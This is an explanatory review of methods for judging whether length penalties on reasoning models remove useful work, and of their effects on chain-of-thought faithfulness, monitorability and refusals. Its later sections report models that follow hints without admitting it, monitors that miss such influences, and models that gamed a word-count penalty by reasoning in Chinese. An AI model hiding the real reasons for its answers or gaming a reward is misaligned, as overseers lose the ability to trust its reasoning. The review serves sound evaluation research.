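Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, measure how much each block of reasoning contributes:

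progress = chance of a correct answer after the block − chance before it

Some researchers split a model's reasoning into blocks, starting a new one at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". At the end of each block, they tell the model that its time is up and ask for its best answer. In one version of the method, they do this 20 times at each cut, and a block's progress is the change in the share of correct answers. If 6 of the 20 answers are correct before a block and 11 are correct after it, the block's progress is 0.25. Progress is 0 if the count stays the same and negative if it falls.

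With twenty samples, the standard error of the difference in this example is about 0.15, so even a gain of 0.25 could be due to chance. Evaluators need to average over many responses.

Total progress is also a poor measure of efficiency. It equals the final chance of success minus the initial one, so forty idle blocks in between would not change it. Qu and colleagues therefore also calculate regret, the average gap between the model's accuracy and a perfect score as it uses its token budget. If accuracy is 40% for the first half of the budget and 80% for the second, the gap is 0.6 and then 0.2, so regret is 0.4. If the model reaches 80% after a quarter of the budget, regret falls to 0.3.

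The team applied this approach to a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. In responses with 6 to 10 blocks, accuracy rose steadily from block to block. In responses with 41 to 45 blocks, later blocks often added nothing and sometimes reduced accuracy. The longer responses probably came from harder problems, but taking a majority vote among several immediate answers worked better than continuing to reason, so the model was not using its extra tokens well.

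Qu and colleagues also used progress as a training reward and compared it with a length penalty. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that averaged 54.5% on five mathematics tests. Ordinary training raised this to 55.0% and the progress reward raised it to 55.9%, while the length penalty lowered it to 50.8%. The penalty shortened responses more, but it apparently removed useful reasoning too.

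An evaluator can use the same measurement to examine what a penalty removed. If the passages that the original model wrote and the trained model leaves out made no progress, they were probably redundant. If they did make progress, the trained model has either dropped useful work or learned to do it another way.

A block of reasoning may rule out a wrong approach without improving the immediate answer, so its benefit appears only in a later block. Each measurement also requires cutting the reasoning, which can itself lower accuracy. If a length penalty has made "Wait" rarer, splitting the text at that word gives fewer, longer blocks, so paragraphs or fixed numbers of tokens are safer units for comparing models.

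### Counting tokens after the first correct answer

A cheaper method is to find where the correct answer first appears and count what follows:

share after the answer = (total tokens − tokens up to the first correct answer) / total tokens

*DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) found that this share was between 32% and 69% in correct responses from Qwen3-32B, depending on the benchmark. Its method uses a much smaller model to steer the large one away from repeated checking as it writes. On one AIME problem, the original model wrote 3,414 thinking tokens, 2,369 of them after the answer. With steering, it wrote 1,461, with 523 after the answer. The text before the answer shrank only from 1,045 tokens to 938, as we would expect if most of the saving came from redundant checks.

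The count relies on hindsight, since the model does not have the answer key. Checking each answer once may confirm most answers and correct a few, but this measure treats every confirmation as waste. In one of Luo and Chen's steered responses, a check restored a solution the model had wrongly excluded. The software may also match a number that appears by coincidence, or an option the model listed but did not choose. The share does not show whether the model skipped work before it reached the answer.

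In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues used this share as a length penalty on correct responses. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own shortest correct responses, then trained it with the penalty. Across seven benchmarks, average response length fell from 8,295 tokens to 6,344, and accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.0%. The team noticed that the trained model also used a different method to check its work less often. Such checks can catch errors that repeating the same calculation would miss.

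A model rewarded for lowering the share can do so without saving any tokens, by doing all its checking before it first states the answer. Total length fell in this experiment, so delayed answers cannot explain the whole result. Still, the share alone is not a reliable way to judge a model trained to reduce it.

### Comparing with cheap baselines

Sometimes the original model could have saved as many tokens without being trained with a length penalty. One way to check is to tell it to be brief, adjust the instruction until its responses are about as long as the trained model's, and compare the two models' accuracy.

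Luo and Chen's brief instruction cut Qwen3-32B's thinking by 28% on AIME 2025 and 40% on graduate-level science. Accuracy rose 3.3 points on AIME and fell 1.0 point on science. But on two mathematics tests, the same instruction cut thinking by only 8% in LG's EXAONE-4.0 and 14% in IBM's Granite-4.2. When Min and colleagues gave a word limit to another Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, it used 56% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 54.3%.

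If a model instructed to reason briefly matches the length and accuracy of the same model trained with a length penalty, the penalty mainly made an existing ability the default. If the instructed model is less accurate at the same length, training has taught the model something further, perhaps which reasoning to keep. The comparison isn't useful if the model ignores the instruction.

A second baseline is a model fine-tuned on the original model's shortest correct responses. Rakotonirina and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem, kept the shortest correct one and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on those they kept. This alone made responses 9% shorter, with accuracy at 69.7%. Adding the penalty brought the total reduction to nearly a quarter, so imitating short responses accounted for less than half of it. Since some of the shortest correct responses will be lucky guesses, evaluators need to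 test the fine-tuned model on fresh questions.

Evaluators can also try to shorten the trained model's responses further. Luo and Chen applied their steering method to a version of Qwen3-32B already trained with a length penalty. Its thinking shrank by another 29% to 52%, with no clear change in accuracy. On 100 olympiad problems, the penalized model scored 64.7%, compared with 70.7% for the original. Steering then removed 42% of its remaining reasoning and lowered its score by only 1.3 points. The penalty may have removed some useful reasoning while leaving plenty that was redundant, although a six-point gap on 100 problems could be due to chance.

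### New tasks that need thorough work

The tests above can miss a loss if few of the benchmark's questions need the removed reasoning. Evaluators also need tasks on which skipping any part can cause an error, as it did for Qwen3-4B on the spelling and refactoring tasks. For example, a model might have to find one contradiction in a contract or return every entry of a long table.

The tasks should differ from the training problems and come in several sizes. If the penalized model does as well on 5-clause contracts as a model trained without a penalty, but worse on 50-clause contracts, it is probably skimming. If the two models perform equally well at every size, the penalty has probably not caused the model to skim this kind of material.

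Rakotonirina and colleagues limited training to mathematics but also tested programming and questions about documents of 8,000 to 2 million words. Responses became 8% to 14% shorter, a much smaller reduction than on mathematics, and accuracy fell by less than two points. The small drop in accuracy is reassuring but not decisive, because accuracy on the document questions was only about 40% at best, so many skipped passages would not have changed the score.

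These tests also need a comparison model that was trained the same way but without a length penalty. Even with that comparison, a good result applies only to the shortcuts that the evaluator tested.

### A worked case with invented numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. A model averages 10,000 thinking tokens and 500 answer tokens, with 80% accuracy. After training with a length penalty, its thinking section shrinks by 60%, to 4,000 tokens, and accuracy is still 80%. The table shows which results would point to each of four explanations. A dash means the evaluator no longer needs the test.

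| Test | Moved | Reworded | Omitted | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when forced to answer right after the thinking section | 45% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Inferences in the thinking section (originally 100) | – | 98 | 40 | 40 |
| Original model's accuracy after deleting the missing inferences | – | – | 74% | 80% |
| Progress made by the missing stretches in the original | – | – | 6 points | 0 points |
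| Thinking tokens before and after the first correct answer (originally 3,500 and 6,500) | – | 1,400 and 2,600 | 1,500 and 2,500 | 3,300 and 700 |
| Original model told to be brief, at 4,000 tokens | – | 79% | 72% | 80% |
| Contradictions found in long contracts (originally 90%) | – | 90% | 65% | 90% |

If forcing an answer right after the thinking section lowers accuracy to 45%, the model has not finished reasoning there. Counting the tokens in the whole response would confirm that the reasoning had moved to the answer section if that section had grown from 500 tokens to 6,500.

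The model has reworded its reasoning. It makes almost as many inferences as before, but uses about 41 tokens for each instead of 100. It still first reaches the correct answer 35% of the way through, so it is checking as much as it used to. Its good results on the contracts suggest that the shorter wording does no harm there.

The trained model omitted useful inferences, since the original model loses six points without them. The trained model may still score 80% because the additional training improved it in other ways. Training the original model in the same way without a length penalty would test this. A score of 86% would show that the omissions lowered the trained model's score by six points. The trained model also skips work on the contracts, so the problem extends beyond the benchmark.

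When the removed reasoning is **redundant**, the original model performs just as well without the missing inferences, which had not brought it closer to an answer. Nearly all the reduction in length comes from reasoning after the first correct answer. The model trained with the length penalty also remains thorough on the contracts.

The contracts matter most when the missing checks are useless on the benchmark but needed elsewhere. In that case, every other test would give the results in the last column, and only the contracts would reveal that the checks are missing.

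If the original model needs the missing inferences but the trained model does well on every task without them, the trained model may have learned to carry them out internally. An increase in accuracy with no written reasoning, for example from 30% for the original model to 55% for the trained one, would support this fifth explanation.

Real reductions in length will often come from both fewer inferences and shorter wording. Suppose a model goes from 100 inferences averaging 100 tokens each to 60 averaging about 67, so the total falls from 10,000 tokens to about 4,000. Sixty inferences at the original length would take 6,000 tokens, so dropping inferences saved 4,000 and shorter wording saved about 2,000. The evaluator still has to find out whether the 40 missing inferences were redundant.

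## Effects on honesty and safety that accuracy does not show

A length penalty can leave a model's accuracy unchanged but alter how it responds to harmful requests or whether it writes down its real reasons for an answer. The written reasons matter because developers read the chain of thought to find out why a model acted as it did. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) lists length penalties among the reasons to expect this oversight to become less reliable.

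Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning states what determined its answer. If a model diagnoses a patient correctly because the prompt mentioned a colleague's opinion, but its chain of thought cites only the symptoms, the reasoning is unfaithful even though the answer is accurate.

### The hint test

Researchers can't directly observe what determined a model's answer, so they change something in the question and see whether the answer changes. In the hint test, which Anthropic researchers used in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the model first answers a multiple-choice question without help, then gets the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches from B to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the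 hint.

faithfulness rate = acknowledged switches to the hinted answer / all switches to the hinted answer

The rate doesn't measure how easily hints sway the model. A model that switches on 200 questions and acknowledges the hint on 100 of them scores 50%. One that switches on 20 and acknowledges the hint on 8 scores 40%, even though it conceals the hint 12 times rather than 100. Some switches happen by chance, because models don't always give the same answer twice. In those cases, leaving the hint out of the reasoning is accurate, but it counts as unfaithful.

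### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Arora and Zanette ran the hint test on their compressed models, searching each chain of thought for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor." They reported that faithfulness fell under length penalties.

The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B in early 2026 reported the opposite, using 5,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. They had a language model read each chain of thought and counted it as faithful only if it used the hint as a reason for the answer. A model that notes the professor's view, says it should work the problem out independently, and then picks the professor's answer passes the keyword search but fails this stricter test.

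They also tested Arora and Zanette's own models. When they counted mentions of the hint, their results matched the original ones within the margin of error for all but one model. When they counted only dependence on the hint, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty. The definition of faithfulness therefore explains most of the dispute. The invented numbers below show how both results can be true of the same responses.

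| | Original model | Penalized model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the hint as a reason | 30 | 45 |
| Mentions the hint, but not as a reason | 40 | 15 |
| Doesn't mention the hint | 30 | 40 |
| Faithfulness, counting mentions | 70% | 60% |
| Faithfulness, counting dependence | 30% | 45% |

Admitting dependence on a hint is closer to what faithfulness means, since a model that follows a hint while claiming independence misleads the reader. But merely mentioning the hint still alerts the reader to it. In this example, the penalized model is more honest overall about what influenced it, but it gives the reader no warning in 40 cases instead of 30.

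How often models mentioned the hint also varied considerably depending on whether it came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. The researchers had to try several positions to match Arora and Zanette's figures. For their main tests, they put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers. Faithfulness rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both put the hint in the same place.

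In a second test, researchers asked each model afterward whether the hint had significantly influenced it. They phrased the question in two forms so that a tendency to say yes would give a model no advantage. When the chain of thought had mentioned the hint, the penalized model admitted the influence more often than the original model did. This was also true when the penalized model was given the original model's reasoning in place of its own. That comparison probably measures willingness to admit an influence more than knowledge of one, because the penalized model hadn't written the reasoning it was asked about.

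### Comparing responses of equal length

A length penalty might raise faithfulness simply by making short responses more common. If the original model was more faithful when it wrote briefly, a model that had learned only to be brief would score higher.

To test this, the researchers sorted Qwen3-4B's switched answers into bands by length. They took the original model's faithfulness in each band and weighted it by how often the penalized model's responses fell there:

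expected faithfulness = sum over bands of (penalized model's share of responses × original model's faithfulness)

Suppose the original model is faithful in 50% of short responses and 20% of long ones, and 20% of its responses are short. Its overall rate is 26%. After training, 60% of responses are short, so the expected rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. If the trained model's actual rate is 55%, the change in length explains 12 points of the 29-point rise but not the other 17, which are 59% of it.

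Those numbers are invented, but the researchers also found about 59% for their most heavily penalized model, so shorter responses alone can't explain the rise. They point out that the calculation doesn't prove that length explains the other 41%. The 59% also includes any effect of the mathematics training itself, because they compared the model with its untrained original. However, models trained with a stronger penalty were more faithful than the others at equal lengths.

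The researchers found no convincing explanation for why the penalty made the model more honest about hints. The penalty applied only to correct mathematics solutions, which contained no hints to acknowledge, so the reward did not obviously encourage this honesty. Faithfulness peaked at about the same response length in every version of the model, and the researchers warn that a stronger penalty could shorten responses past that peak and reverse the result. The strongest penalty they managed cut responses to about 15% of their original tokens.

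### Predicting the model's other answers

A chain of thought can also be judged by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure: a fixed cap, a target length stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other responses to the same question. With three different targets, this gave 15 trained settings.

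The team showed other language models a question and the trained model's answer, and had them predict its answer to a similar question, with and without its chain of thought:

gain = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If reasoning raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The original models had gains of 30% to 38%. Length pressure lowered the gain significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. In Olmo3-7B, a target length shortened the reasoning by about 70% and lowered the gain from 38% to about 21%. But in Qwen3-8B, the reward for relative brevity shortened the reasoning by 65%, and the gain rose from 30% to 33%.

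Most of the losses came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. When predicting diabetes from patient records, the original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the rest, and its explanations cited glucose as the deciding factor. With a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes 91% of the time for patients in the diabetic range, about half the time for prediabetic patients and a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its explanations still cited glucose, but the gain fell from 77% to 12% because even a complete explanation doesn't let a reader predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next.

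This is a loose use of the word "faithfulness," since the model may be describing each decision correctly. The unpredictability is still a loss for a hospital that relies on the explanation, and a mathematics score would not reveal it. Some of the inconsistency may come from the additional training rather than from the length pressure.

### Detecting an outside influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, meaning whether a second model (the monitor) can tell from the chain of thought alone that something in the prompt changed the answer. They scored it from 0 to 1, combining the influences the monitor caught with the false alarms it avoided.

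When the influence was the user's own opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains of thought still opened with a summary of the user's views. On medical questions with a misleading remark about what colleagues or other doctors believe, most trained models lost 0.1 or less. The exceptions were the three models trained with the tightest target, 512 tokens, which all lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

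The failures took two forms. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the remark, and the monitor classified 40% of its responses as ignoring it, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B still mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument in 37% of responses, up from 11%. A keyword search would have counted those responses as faithful because they mention the remark.

How far training had shortened the reasoning mattered more than its absolute length. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer chains of thought than the capped Qwen3-8B, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. This may be because each model has its own usual way of explaining an answer, which heavy compression disrupts.

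MacDermott and colleagues (2025) used a word-count penalty in an earlier experiment. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, but the models learned to cheat by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the software probably counted whole sentences as single words.

### Where the results depend on the measure

| Question about the chain of thought | Result under length pressure |
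|---|---|
| Does it mention the hint? | Less often, in Arora and Zanette's models |
| Does it give the hint as a reason? | More often, in the same models and two others |
| Does it help predict similar answers? | Usually less |
| Does it reveal the influence of the user's opinion? | About as well as before |
| Does it reveal the influence of a misleading medical remark? | Slightly less well, and much less at the tightest target |

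These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. They show that a much shorter chain of thought can still reveal what influenced an answer, and that length alone is not a reliable sign of whether it does. Evaluators should test for outside influences to catch them, and use the prediction test to learn which factors drive a model's decisions. As in most studies of length penalties, the models were small and their length training used mathematics problems.

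### Shorter refusals

The two researchers also gave about 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception to versions of three models trained with and without a length penalty, and had a language model sort the responses. With the penalty, terse refusals rose by roughly 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 3 in Nemotron-Nano, while refusals with an explanation became rarer. The share of requests the models complied with changed only slightly, and in different directions.

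The penalty changed how the models refused much more than whether they refused. A terse refusal stops a fraudster as well as a polite one does, but it leaves someone with a legitimate question about fraud without an explanation and perhaps without a safer alternative. The smallest of the three increases is the least certain, since chance would produce a gap that large about once in 60 comparisons. The test covered only one kind of harmful request.

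### Safety losses that differ by method

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found larger changes when they compared models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with shortened versions of themselves. They tried the most methods on Qwen3-8B:

- L1, which trains the model to match a target length or stay under it
- an instruction to be concise
- TokenSkip, which leaves out less important tokens
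- DPO, a method that trains on pairs of responses, here pairs in which the better response was also the shorter one

The table shows the percentage of 400 harmful requests that got a safe response, the percentage of harmful agent tasks the model completed (lower is safer), how often the model recognized that a text didn't contain the answer to a question, and accuracy on questions in 29 languages.

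| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses | Harmful tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognized | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1, match the target | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| L1, stay under the target | 58.0% | 61.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| Instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
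| DPO | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 65.6% |

L1 reduced safe responses by 10 to 11 points while improving multilingual accuracy. TokenSkip mainly harmed multilingual accuracy. Safe responses fell by less than four points with TokenSkip and DPO, which could be due to chance with 400 requests, but L1's larger drops are unlikely to be.

The damage also depends on the starting model. One 1.5-billion-parameter model gave safe responses to only 21.5% of the requests before L1, and L1 barely changed its safety. However, the model's recognition of unanswerable questions fell from 51.0% to 34.6%.

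Shorter reasoning may not itself cause the loss of safety. The instruction to be concise lowered Qwen3-8B's safety even though its reasoning on those requests grew from 682 tokens to 880. Merging another 8-billion-parameter model with a second model by averaging their parameters cut reasoning on the same requests from 1,378 tokens to 224, yet safe responses rose from 71.5% to 75.2%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that further training may overwrite what a model learned about safety, or that a shorter chain of thought leaves less room to consider possible harm. These two cases make the first explanation more plausible for trained models, but it can't explain why an instruction alone lowered safety.

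The DPO results suggest that the losses are avoidable. DPO had a small effect on Qwen3-8B and raised the rate of safe responses in two other models by 4 and 11 points. However, its savings were modest, as Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 19% shorter on two easier mathematics tests and slightly longer on AIME problems. The team can't say whether the method or the choice of training pairs protected the models.

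Higher safety scores need the same scrutiny. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined other efficiency methods, such as storing parameters less precisely. It found that when these methods made models look safer, the models had mostly tried to comply with harmful requests and failed, rather than refused.

### Safety losses inside a single score

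Zeng and colleagues combine each result with the length of the reasoning:

score = (result / original result)² × √(original length / length)

A score above 1 is supposed to mean a net benefit. The formula was applied to a version of QwQ-32B-Preview trained with O1-Pruner, a method that reduces token use while trying to preserve accuracy. Safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, and reasoning on those requests fell from 1,718 tokens to 847. The safety term in the formula is 0.71 and the length term is 1.42, so the score is 1.02. This counts as a slight improvement because the reasoning is half as long, even though the model gives an unsafe response to about 40 more of the 400 requests.

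Averaging over several qualities hides losses in the same way. Qwen3-8B trained with L1 to match a target length scores 0.81 for safety, 1.39 for multilingual accuracy and 1.29 for unanswerable questions. The average is 1.16, which looks like a clear gain despite the loss in safety. Zeng and colleagues therefore report each score separately and recommend publishing the plain change in percentage points beside it.
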